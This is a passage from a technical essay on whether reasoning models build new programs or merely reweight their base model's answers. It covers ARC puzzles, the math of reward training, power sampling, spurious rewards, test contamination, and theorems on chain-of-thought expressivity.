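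Interconnects proposes that the real search happens during training, and that the model then answers each user with a single chain of thought, using learned habits. This removes the tree search from Chollet's account but is compatible with its main claim. Even if proposing and testing rules is a stored habit, applying it to a new puzzle can produce a rule that the model had not stored.

### Judging a program without running it

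Chollet saw two weaknesses in o3 compared with the program search he had hoped for. One was that its programs are instructions in words, which no interpreter can run. So a model has to evaluate whether they fit the task, and its evaluation may be wrong on unfamiliar problems, where it matters most.

This is less of a problem when a model can run code. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how o3 checks a solution when it has no easy test. The model writes a slow but simple second program, runs both programs on small random inputs and compares the outputs. OpenAI reports that o3 found this strategy through reinforcement learning, without people designing it. In one published example, o3 generated short strings of a's and b's, and its fast program matched the slow one on all of them.

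Running both programs catches errors in the fast one, but it can't catch a misreading of the problem, because both would then give the same wrong answer. Chollet's worry still applies to a model that works on a grid puzzle entirely in words, since it may miscount when checking its answer, just as it did when producing it.

### Learning without human-written reasoning

The other weakness, in Chollet's view, was that o3 could not learn to write and judge its programs by itself, the way AlphaZero learned to play Go. He thought it relied instead on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled.

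A month later, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length from rewards alone. So reasoning models don't need human-labelled reasoning, at least in mathematics and programming. OpenAI seems to have found the same with o1. Interconnects quotes the company as saying that a model trained by reinforcement learning to improve its own chains of thought can do better than one that learns from chains written by people. These results make it less likely that o3 depended heavily on human-written reasoning, though they don't show how much was used to train it.

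A weaker version of the objection still holds. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and no examples of human play, whereas R1-Zero started from human mathematics and code and practised on problems with reference answers. In the 2026 interview, Brown said that learning without human data had worked for Go but not for the video game StarCraft, and that it isn't practical for language models.

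Brown's interviewer, Francois Chaubard, asked how a model trained only on bubble sort, a slow method of ordering a list, could discover the faster merge sort. Brown conceded that it probably couldn't. He argued that a model with more varied training might write the faster method once in a very large number of attempts, and that the method's speed would make it easy to recognise. Chaubard suggested that human programs guide a model's search through possible programs, and Brown agreed. Pretraining already has this role in Chollet's account, where it supplies the parts and guides which combinations the model tries. But R1-Zero contradicts Chollet's claim that people must also show the model how to reason.

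### Ninety-six tokens and 138,000

By December 2025, ARC Prize was describing the idea differently, suggesting that a chain of thought can be read as a program, written in ordinary words, that moves the model from one latent state to the next. A latent state is the set of numbers the network uses to represent what it has read and written so far. Writing "the third column has three coloured cells" changes that state and makes the next step easier to predict.

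This wording doesn't assume a tree or an evaluator, so it fits what OpenAI's staff have said. It is also a weaker claim, because any text changes a model's latent state, and by this definition alone even a poem or a page of rambling would be a program. To support Chollet's original claim, the steps must also be how the model solves the puzzle.

ARC Prize gives the example of a single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens to solve, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000. ARC Prize calls the longer chains of reasoning longer programs and says they leave more room for exploration and checking, even when the puzzle doesn't need it.

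If 96 tokens are enough to solve the puzzle, most of the 138,000 can't be instructions that the solution requires. The long chain is better described as a short program plus a record of the search for it, or of repeated checks on it. Chollet's phrase "the program itself (the CoT)" doesn't separate the program from that record. In the bar puzzle, a chain that tries "keep the leftmost bar", rejects it and settles on "keep the tallest bar" contains two candidate programs and a test, and only the second program solves the puzzle.

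The short chain poses another problem for Chollet's account, because 96 tokens leave little room for written search. Gemini 3 Pro therefore either worked out the rule inside its layers or recognised a familiar kind of puzzle. Recognition is plausible, since there are signs that ARC data was well represented in Gemini 3's training. In Chollet's terms, Gemini 3 Pro may have fetched a stored program for a puzzle on which the other model searched at length.

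### What Chollet and Knoop said in 2026

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues repeated the latent-state description in January 2026. They now treat long chains of thought, like evolutionary program search, as a kind of "refinement loop", a process that repeatedly improves a program or a model using feedback. Such loops can also run outside the model. Poetiq's software, which runs Gemini 3 Pro in one, raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

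They rank the invention of "chain-of-thought synthesis" with that of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They also say reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to adapt to tasks beyond what the models already know. But they expect reliable results only where the pretraining data covers the subject and the task provides feedback that a program can check. They argue that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way, and call for new methods that would separate reasoning from knowledge.

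In 2024 Chollet thought that language models had plenty of knowledge but lacked a way to recombine it. In 2026 he and his colleagues identify the coverage of that knowledge as the main limit. Both can be true if a model recombines knowledge well in subjects where it has plenty and badly elsewhere. This dependence on coverage makes the puzzle scores harder to interpret, because solving a puzzle is good evidence of a new program only if the puzzle is far enough from the training data. Chollet and colleagues think that the public and private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have become too similar to guarantee this, and they cannot say how much the similarity has raised the scores.

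## The case that reasoning gains are still pattern completion

Chollet and colleagues think reasoning models can adapt to new tasks, within limits set by their training data. Other researchers attribute the models' higher scores to better use of patterns from pretraining. These researchers make a weak claim and a strong claim, and people often confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

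The weak claim is that training with outcome rewards only changes how often the model gives answers that the base model already gives. If a base model finds the tallest-bar rule in one attempt out of a hundred, training makes it find the rule nearly every time. The strong claim is that the chain of thought only looks like reasoning, and the model follows no general procedure. The model would write "count each column" because such sentences tend to come before right answers, then print a grid that resembles others it has seen.

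The weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false. The base model may have counted the columns and compared the counts in its one successful attempt, and reweighting would then make a genuine procedure more common. The weak claim is about where a skill came from, so a model could synthesise programs without contradicting it, provided the base model sometimes did so too.

Most of the published arguments support only the weak claim. *On the Limits of RLVR* describes reward training as a "conservative reweighting mechanism". In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that RLVR brings out abilities the base model already had, at least at the scale of open-source training. Yue and colleagues reached a similar view by giving base and trained models many attempts at each problem. None of them says the models lack general procedures. The computer scientist Subbarao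 Kambhampati comes closer to the strong claim, though he qualifies it.

### Why reward training reweights the base model

The weak claim has a mathematical basis in the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference. Suppose the reference is the base model, and ignore clipping. For one question, let π_ref(y) be the base model's probability of writing response y, π(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

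J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sums run over all possible responses. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

The values π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*)

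Z doesn't depend on the trained model. D_KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible result of training is therefore π*, the base model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the weight of every right response grows by a factor of exp(1/β), while wrong responses keep their old weight. The odds of a right answer therefore grow by the same factor, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A base model that was right 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99) becomes right 99.6% of the time (odds of about 222 to 1).

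This large improvement adds no new solutions. A response that had zero probability before training still has zero probability, and if the base model wrote one correct solution twice as often as another, so does the trained model. *On the Limits of RLVR* reports that real training, unlike the formula, tends to concentrate on fewer of the correct solutions and occasionally loses some that the base model could find.

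### Similar gains without training

If training only reweights the base model, a different way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same result. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the probability of each whole response to a power α and rescaled, which makes likely responses even more likely. The formula above gives the same distribution if the reward is the base model's own log-probability for the response, with α = 1 + 1/β. In their experiments, α = 4 worked best.

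Existing software can sharpen each token's distribution separately, by sampling at a low temperature, but this gives a different result from sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Suppose a model can begin with A, which leads to one response with a probability of 0.4, or with B, which leads to two responses with a probability of 0.3 each. Ordinary sampling begins with B 60% of the time. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power increases this to about 84%. Raising the probabilities of whole responses to the fourth power instead favours A, which is then chosen about 61% of the time, because A leads to the single most likely response. Karan and Du suggest that sharpening whole responses helps with reasoning because it avoids openings that look promising but lead only to unlikely continuations.

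Nobody can compute the power of every possible response, so the software approximates it with Metropolis-Hastings, a standard statistical method. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or discards the new version. The rule for this choice favours text to which the base model assigns a higher probability, and no answer key or test is involved. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

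Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO on three small models. They trained with GRPO on competition mathematics problems, which are similar to the 500 problems in MATH-500 but unlike the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval.

| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
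| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling achieved more than 85% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models, and low temperature alone achieved more than half. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for all three models. Its largest win over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi, means little because that GRPO run made the model worse. Karan and Du also found that GRPO's responses were mostly ones to which the base model assigned high probability, as the weak claim predicts.

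But the method is a form of test-time search. It generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and uses the base model's own probabilities to judge the output. The results therefore suggest that the base model had the skill, but not that it can use the skill without searching.

The comparison also leaves out long reasoning. On MATH-500, GRPO's responses averaged 671 tokens and the base model's averaged 600. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by contrast, learned to write thousands of tokens on hard problems. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) extends power sampling by using the model's uncertainty to guide it.

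### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. They used GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward between runs. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
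| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a common but incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B must already have had whatever produced the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python and predicts the output itself because it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python, and those answers were right more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to 95.6%.

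Much of the gain was possible without training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't normally reason this way, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, rewarding format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so rewarding them also reinforces many sound steps.

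Random rewards change the model because of GRPO's clipping. While a token's probability stays near its old value, random pushes up and down cancel out on average. Once it rises past the upper bound, clipping removes the upward pushes and the downward ones bring it back. Below the lower bound, the opposite happens. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. If the clipping parameter ε is 0.2, the token's upper bound is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push this token up. Tokens that were already likely therefore become likelier. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and scores rose or fell by chance.

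The effect depends heavily on the model. Wrong and random rewards rarely helped the Llama models or OLMo2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

Qwen may also have been trained on the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none and correctly answered 2%. If Qwen has memorised many of the answers, training that makes its most likely outputs even more likely can raise its score without improving its mathematics.

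This also weakens Karan and Du's results for the Qwen models on MATH-500, since power sampling would favour a remembered solution. The low starting scores are another problem. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for the drop this formatting caused.

Contamination may not explain all of the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that probably didn't overlap with Qwen's, and reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is. The model may still have seen the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation and claims to identify the layers where training switches Qwen from reasoning to recall.

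To rule out remembered answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps, with 700 for training and 300 for validation at each length. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards had little lasting effect, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

The result suggests that informative rewards do more than help the model recall memorised answers, because it can't have memorised answers to random expressions. But the test used a graded reward instead of a right-or-wrong one. An estimate of 6,500 for an answer of 6,490.42 would get almost half the full reward, so some of the improvement could come from better approximations. Sixteen attempts are also too few to show what the base model could never do.

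Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards worked clearly better than the others on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed scores on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words, which they take as a sign of real learning. Their experiments show that a rise in a benchmark score can come entirely from behaviour the model already had, but not that all rises do.

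### Kambhampati's account

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) explain reasoning models using an old AI scheme called generate and test, in which a base model generates plausible solutions and a verifier tests them. The verifier can work alongside the model while it answers a question, as in a system from Kambhampati's group where an outside verifier checks each proposed plan and sends criticism back to the model. Reward training moves the test into the generator, which Kambhampati and colleagues describe as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters".

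Suppose a model writes a hundred plans for stacking some blocks and a verifier accepts five. Training makes plans like those five more common. The model can then produce acceptable plans without a verifier, but it may have learned only to produce plans close to those that passed before, not to check them. This is a kind of approximate retrieval. The model's plans would improve on familiar problems but might not on unfamiliar ones.

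Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the training method is consistent with pattern completion. Because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, they consider it close to sampling many answers from a model and training it to imitate the good ones. They also argue that spreading the reward this way encourages longer answers, so the growing length of DeepSeek's chains of thought is poor evidence of better reasoning.

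They are equally sceptical of words such as "aha" and "wait". A model trained on human writing will reproduce the phrases people use when they change their minds. Writing "aha" only adds one token to the text the model is continuing, but every later prediction can depend on that token, so the word could still have an effect.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the extra text helps. They speculate that it works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some added text A that makes the model more likely to succeed:

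P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone)

Training would then teach the model to find a useful A for each task. The added text can make sense to a reader, like the sentence about Python that raised Qwen's score by 15 points, but it doesn't have to. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite experiments in which models trained on incorrect working still improved.

They say that a chain of thought doesn't have to mean anything to a human reader, and that users shouldn't trust an answer just because the working looks sensible. They don't say that a chain of thought can never be meaningful, and they leave room for research into how it helps the model.

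Compiling a verifier into a generator could also produce a general procedure. A compiled program still carries out the original program's steps. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves mention a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists of moving the test into the generator. If a verifier rejects every plan with an illegal move, a model might learn which plans passed, or it might learn what makes a move legal. The training signal is the same in both cases, so only the model's internals or its behaviour on unfamiliar problems can show which it learned.

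### A one-in-a-billion solution

Taken literally, the claim that training adds no new solutions is almost trivial. A language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so it gives some probability to every text, including every correct proof. The same is true of a program that picks tokens at random, so even training that turned this program into a capable mathematician would count as only reweighting texts it could already produce.

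If a base model writes a solution once in a billion attempts, someone sampling one answer per second would wait about 32 years for it on average. In the formula above, one round of training at β = 0.1 raises the solution's probability to about one in 45,000. If developers then make the trained model the new reference, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, a second round raises it to about 33% and a third to 99.99%. With DeepSeek's β of 0.001, a single round would multiply the odds by about 10^434. Each round only reweights the previous model's outputs, yet the final model routinely gives an answer that the base model almost never gave.

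However, the formula describes an ideal. With 16 attempts per group, a one-in-a-billion solution would appear about once in 60 million groups, so real training would have to learn something easier first to reach it.

Suppose a solution has nine steps and the base model gets each one right one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance of getting all nine right is one in a billion. Practice on problems that need only one or two of these steps might raise the success rate for each step to 90%, and the chance of getting all nine right would then be about 39%. The base model could already produce each step, but it would almost never have combined all nine correctly. Combining familiar parts in a new way is what Chollet means by synthesising a program, so in this case reweighting and synthesis describe the same change.

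Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that training can favour longer chains of thought that repeatedly propose, check and revise answers. Models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, so these chains are more likely to end correctly and be rewarded. After enough training, the model may regularly write long, coherent solutions that the base model would hardly ever have produced.

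They also concede that the weak claim is largely true when answers are limited to fewer than about 8,000 tokens, the set of training problems is narrow and rewards depend only on whether the answer is right. A model trained this way tends to find one successful answer and repeat it. In their experiments on competition mathematics, outcome rewards rarely led a model to solve hard problems that the base model had failed to solve in many attempts. Rewards for individual steps led to such solutions much more often.

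By Setlur and Kumar's account, we would expect reweighting to explain most of the gain in Karan and Du's GRPO runs, because the runs had short answers and a narrow set of problems. To test the weak claim for longer training, researchers have to say how rare a solution must be before it counts as missing from the base model. The nine-step solution is new if the limit is one success in a thousand attempts, but no experiment could find a new solution if any probability above zero counts as present in the base model.

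## The case that a next-token predictor can also run programs

Reweighting changes which texts a model is likely to write, but leaves open what the model must compute to write them. On a third view of reasoning models, "next-token prediction" describes only a system's interface, the form in which it takes in data and gives out results. A calculator that printed its answers one digit at a time would still do arithmetic. The chain rule of probability lets us describe any process that produces text as next-token prediction, including one that runs a program.

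*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) trains a model to use reasoning for next-token prediction. The model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary text, and earns a reward if its prediction matches the actual token.

Most of the support for the interface view comes from theorems and experiments on small models. They address which programs a next-token predictor could run, which it can learn from examples, and which it can learn from rewards.

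### Each written token adds serial work

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using only the results of the layers below it. A 60-layer model that answers immediately can therefore perform only about 60 steps that depend on one another, however long the question is. Each token the model writes enters the bottom layer and passes through all 60 again, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens allows up to 60,000 dependent steps.

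Some problems seem to need step-by-step computation. Suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, and the input lists every shuffle. The obvious way to find where the cups end up is to apply the shuffles in order. A network of fixed depth can't find the final positions for arbitrarily long lists unless there is a shortcut. Most complexity theorists believe there isn't one, though nobody has proved it.

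In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering an input of length n.

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of circuits of fixed depth |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but still not whether one point in a directed graph can reach another |
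| About n | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, such as tracking the cups |
| About n² | Whether one point in a directed graph can reach another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so a short remark before the answer adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the positive results by showing that a transformer that writes t tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The text serves as the machine's memory, and the transformer's attention mechanism looks up what the machine stored earlier.

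The proof allows the network's numbers to gain digits slowly as the text grows. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention and slightly non-standard normalisation, and the claim that models without written steps are less capable depends on unproved conjectures. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result for numbers of finite precision, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on the growing digits. But all these results concern inputs of unbounded length, so they don't establish whether a particular 60-layer model needs to write anything to solve a particular small puzzle.

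### A commercial model as a general-purpose computer

These proofs use idealised networks with hand-picked weights. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) instead used a model Google had already trained, gemini-1.5-pro-001.

Schuurmans and colleagues started from a Lag system, a simple kind of computer from 1963. It holds a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it finds the rule that matches the symbols at the front of the string, adds that rule's output to the back and deletes the first symbol. They proved that 2,027 rules, each matching two symbols, are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They then found a single prompt that made Gemini apply every rule correctly when it always chose its most likely token. A model that applies every rule correctly can run any program,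 one rule at a time.

This required an unusual way of generating text. A new token normally goes directly after the text the model has just read, but here it goes to the end of a string that may be much longer than the model can read at once. The model's window then moves along by one symbol. The string provides unlimited memory, which no chatbot has, and people wrote the rules that the model follows. The result shows that a next-token predictor can carry out any program it receives, but not that it can find the program a new puzzle requires.

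### Sixteen bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A model can compute it by writing the parity so far after each bit:

```
bits             1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 1
running parity   1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1
```

Each digit in the lower row depends on only two others, the digit to its left and the bit above it. If they match, the model writes 0, and if they differ it writes 1. The last digit is the answer, and it is 1 because the string contains nine 1s. This four-case rule, applied at each digit, gives the right answer for all 65,536 strings of this length and for longer strings.

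Unlike the cups, parity does have a shortcut. A shallow transformer can average the bits in one layer and work out from the average whether the count is odd. This is hard to learn because changing any one bit changes the answer. A procedure that uses most of the bits, even 15 of 16, does no better than chance, so its score doesn't show that it is close. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) cites results that, for the parity of an unknown subset of n bits, common training methods need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ. When the training text includes the running parity, the model can learn each two-bit step separately.

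Malach generalises this to any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, using a far simpler model than a transformer. His linear predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the tokens so far. It can't compute even the parity of two bits in one step. But choosing the highest-scoring token is a nonlinear operation, so the predictor can compute more functions over a series of predictions. Malach proves that for every efficiently computable function, some dataset exists from which the predictor will learn to approximate it.

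The dataset has to spell out the intermediate steps, and Malach proposes counting them among the resources that learning requires. For the parity of n bits, he shows that a predictor that combines k bits at a time needs only about n/k written tokens, but each step becomes exponentially harder to learn as k grows.

He also trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention mechanism on multiplications of four-digit numbers with all the working shown. It got 96.9% of new ones exactly right, compared with a previously published 5.3% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had no such specialised training, so the comparison mainly shows how much detailed working helps, and nobody has written out the working for most problems people want a model to solve.

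A model that gives only an answer may still be carrying out a procedure that it first learned by writing out the steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then, as training removes those steps starting from the left, learn to give the parity without writing any steps.

### When worked solutions are rare

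Text on the web contains many more bare answers than careful derivations. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) reproduced this imbalance in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* by training small transformers from scratch to compute the parity of 50 random bits. A share p of the examples gave the running parity, and the rest gave only the answer.

With p at 0.25, a model trained only on next-token prediction was right just half the time when it always chose its most likely token, even after 50,000 updates on 256 examples each. Yet it had learned the running parity. When it sampled from its probabilities instead, it wrote the full working about a quarter of the time and got it right, and otherwise it guessed.

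A count of 80 examples, 20 long and 60 short, shows why the model gave wrong answers when it chose the most likely token. All the long examples begin with the first bit of the string, because that is the parity so far, and about 30 of the short ones begin with the same bit by chance. Of these 50, 30 stop there and 20 continue. A model that matches these frequencies and picks the most likely token each time will therefore write the first bit and stop. Stopping is the more likely choice whenever p is below 1/3, and accuracy in the experiments changed at about that point.

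Reinforcement learning fixed this very quickly. With GRPO and a reward for the final answer only, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues explain the mechanism with STaR, an older algorithm that discards a model's wrong answers and trains it on the right ones. If the model writes 80 answers in the proportions above, all 20 long answers are right, but only 30 of the short ones are. Long answers make up 40% of what remains, which is already above the threshold. The odds of a long answer double in every round:

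p_next = 2p / (1 + p)

Even if only 1% of the examples showed the working, six rounds would raise the share to 39%. For a linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that training succeeds in a reasonable number of steps unless long solutions are exponentially rare. The proof uses a reward that checks the working as well as the answer.

Next-token training taught the model the procedure, and the rewards then taught it to use that procedure every time. The effect of the rewards is reweighting, as in the formula for training with a penalty, but the model also runs a program. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and the model had seen roughly 10⁷ examples, so it can't have been recalling answers.

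In a harder test, Tsilivis and colleagues trained small models to multiply five-digit numbers, and a quarter of the examples included the working. When the models always chose the most likely next token, their accuracy rose from almost 0 to nearly 100% during reinforcement learning, so anyone who looked only at those answers would have concluded that the skill was new. With seven-digit numbers and working in 10% of the examples, the models never learned to write out the working in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning then failed as well.

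Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, with worked steps in only 5% of the examples. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with worked steps in every example. It then kept improving, and its answers no longer looked like the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that the model had started to draw on its original pretraining. That is plausible, but its training data, unlike the parity model's, is too large for anyone to count the relevant solutions.

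### Rewards without worked examples

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, trained a model without any worked solutions. The model receives a starting point and the jumbled links of two chains, and must output the end of the chain that contains the starting point. If the chains are 3→8→1→6 and 5→2→7→4 and the start is 8, the answer is 6. The model writes numbers until it writes 6 or 4, and it earns a reward only for 6. If an unproved conjecture like the one used for the cups is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in one step for chains of every length.

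Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, under certain technical assumptions, a one-layer transformer rewarded only for its final answer learns to follow the chain link by link without being shown how. The training problems must include enough easy ones, in which the start is close to the end. The model then also solves problems with longer distances than those in training. Without easy problems, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow, and even an exponentially long training run leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

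A model could move along the correct chain mostly backwards and occasionally forwards, still reach 6, and earn the same reward as a model that went straight there. The mathematics of this training process favours the direct route, but even in a problem this small, a perfect score doesn't show which procedure the model used.

The proof makes it harder to argue that outcome rewards can only select solutions that people have written down. But it depends on the network having a slight ability at the start, which training then amplifies. A one-layer network with a few possible moves will produce a correct chain by chance fairly often, while a language model working on a hard mathematical problem has far more ways to go wrong.

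### How training text can hide the plan

Theorems about what a transformer can compute don't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that ordinary next-token training can prevent a model from learning to plan. The clearest example is their graph task, in which several paths lead out from a centre.

Models there learn to look up one link at a time, a shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan call a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once a model relies on this shortcut, only the first node of the path, one token per example, can still teach it to plan. To get that node right, the model must chain several lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the result no better than a guess. With ten possible lookups at each of five steps, it would have to search 100,000 combinations without any sign of being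 close.

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, models fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly but chose a path at random on new graphs of the same shape, which gives about 20% accuracy when there are five paths. When given a random first node, most of the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, failed in the same way, so the failure doesn't come from the transformer's limited depth.

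Even small models trained from scratch learned the task when the path was reversed, because each step from the goal back to the centre has only one possible continuation. The failure on the forward path doesn't contradict Malach, because his training data supply the intermediate steps before the answer, whereas the forward path requires the model to produce the result of a hidden calculation in its first token.

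*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduced the failure and then tried a tree-shaped task in which the earlier nodes don't reveal the next one. On this task, next-token training began to teach planning, although training the model to predict several tokens ahead worked better. The main cause of the failure therefore seems to be that earlier nodes in the training text reveal the next one, not that the model produces one token at a time.

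A reasoning model could get around the problem by writing the path backwards in its chain of thought and then copying it out forwards. But outcome rewards can reinforce this method only if the model sometimes tries it. If it only ever guesses the first node, one guess in five earns a reward when there are five paths, and those rewards provide very little information about how to choose on the next graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan's objection therefore remains serious for any skill that is absent from the pretraining text and unlikely to turn up by chance.

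### If every computation is a program

A different objection to the universality results is that, if any computation counts as running a program, it is trivial to say that reasoning models run programs. A model that had memorised every answer would also count as running one.

Schuurmans and colleagues prove that for every language model that always gives the same output for the same input, there is a Lag system that behaves identically. They construct it by writing one rule for each text the model could read. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of three tokens, that makes 10¹⁵ rules. The resulting list meets the formal definition of a program, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

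The claim that a next-token predictor runs a program is meaningful only if the program is much shorter than a list of its answers and works on inputs the model hasn't seen. The running parity meets this test easily, since its four cases cover 10¹⁵ strings. Real models probably fall between this and pure memorisation, using procedures that work on many inputs but fail on others.

Even a short, general program needn't be new. Tsilivis and colleagues' model runs the same procedure on every string, and it learned that procedure during training. In Chollet's terms, it fetches a stored program, whereas he claimed that o3 put together a new program for each puzzle. The theorems don't show that reasoning models synthesise programs, but they remove one argument against it. A program synthesiser is itself a program, so a next-token predictor with enough room to write could run one.

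### What is left to dispute

Two people who agree that a model both predicts tokens and runs programs can still disagree about almost everything else in its answer to the 16-bit problem.

They may disagree about where the procedure came from. Tsilivis and colleagues' model learned the running parity from its training text, while Ran-Milo and colleagues' model learned its method through rewards. Nobody outside the company can inspect a commercial reasoning model's training text, so researchers have to compare the model with its base model to see which solutions the base model already had.

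They may also doubt that the written steps produce the answer. If someone changes the ninth digit of the running parity from 1 to 0, a model that relies on its written steps should get every later digit wrong and finish with 0. A model that still answers 1 must have found the parity another way.

The model may have learned the wrong rule. If its training strings never contained more than four 1s, the rule "answer 1 when there are one or three 1s" would fit them all but fail on the string above, which has nine. The colour rule in the bar puzzle has the same defect.

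A model that has learned the right rule may still apply it correctly only to some inputs. The four cases of running parity apply to a string of any length, but a model that handles 50 bits perfectly may lose track of its position at 500, or fail when the question uses the words "odd" and "even" instead of digits.

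## Whether outcome rewards teach solutions the base model lacked

If training with outcome rewards only reweights a base model's answers, the base model should solve every problem the trained model solves, given enough attempts. If training teaches new solutions, the base model should still fail some of those problems after as many attempts as it is practical to run.

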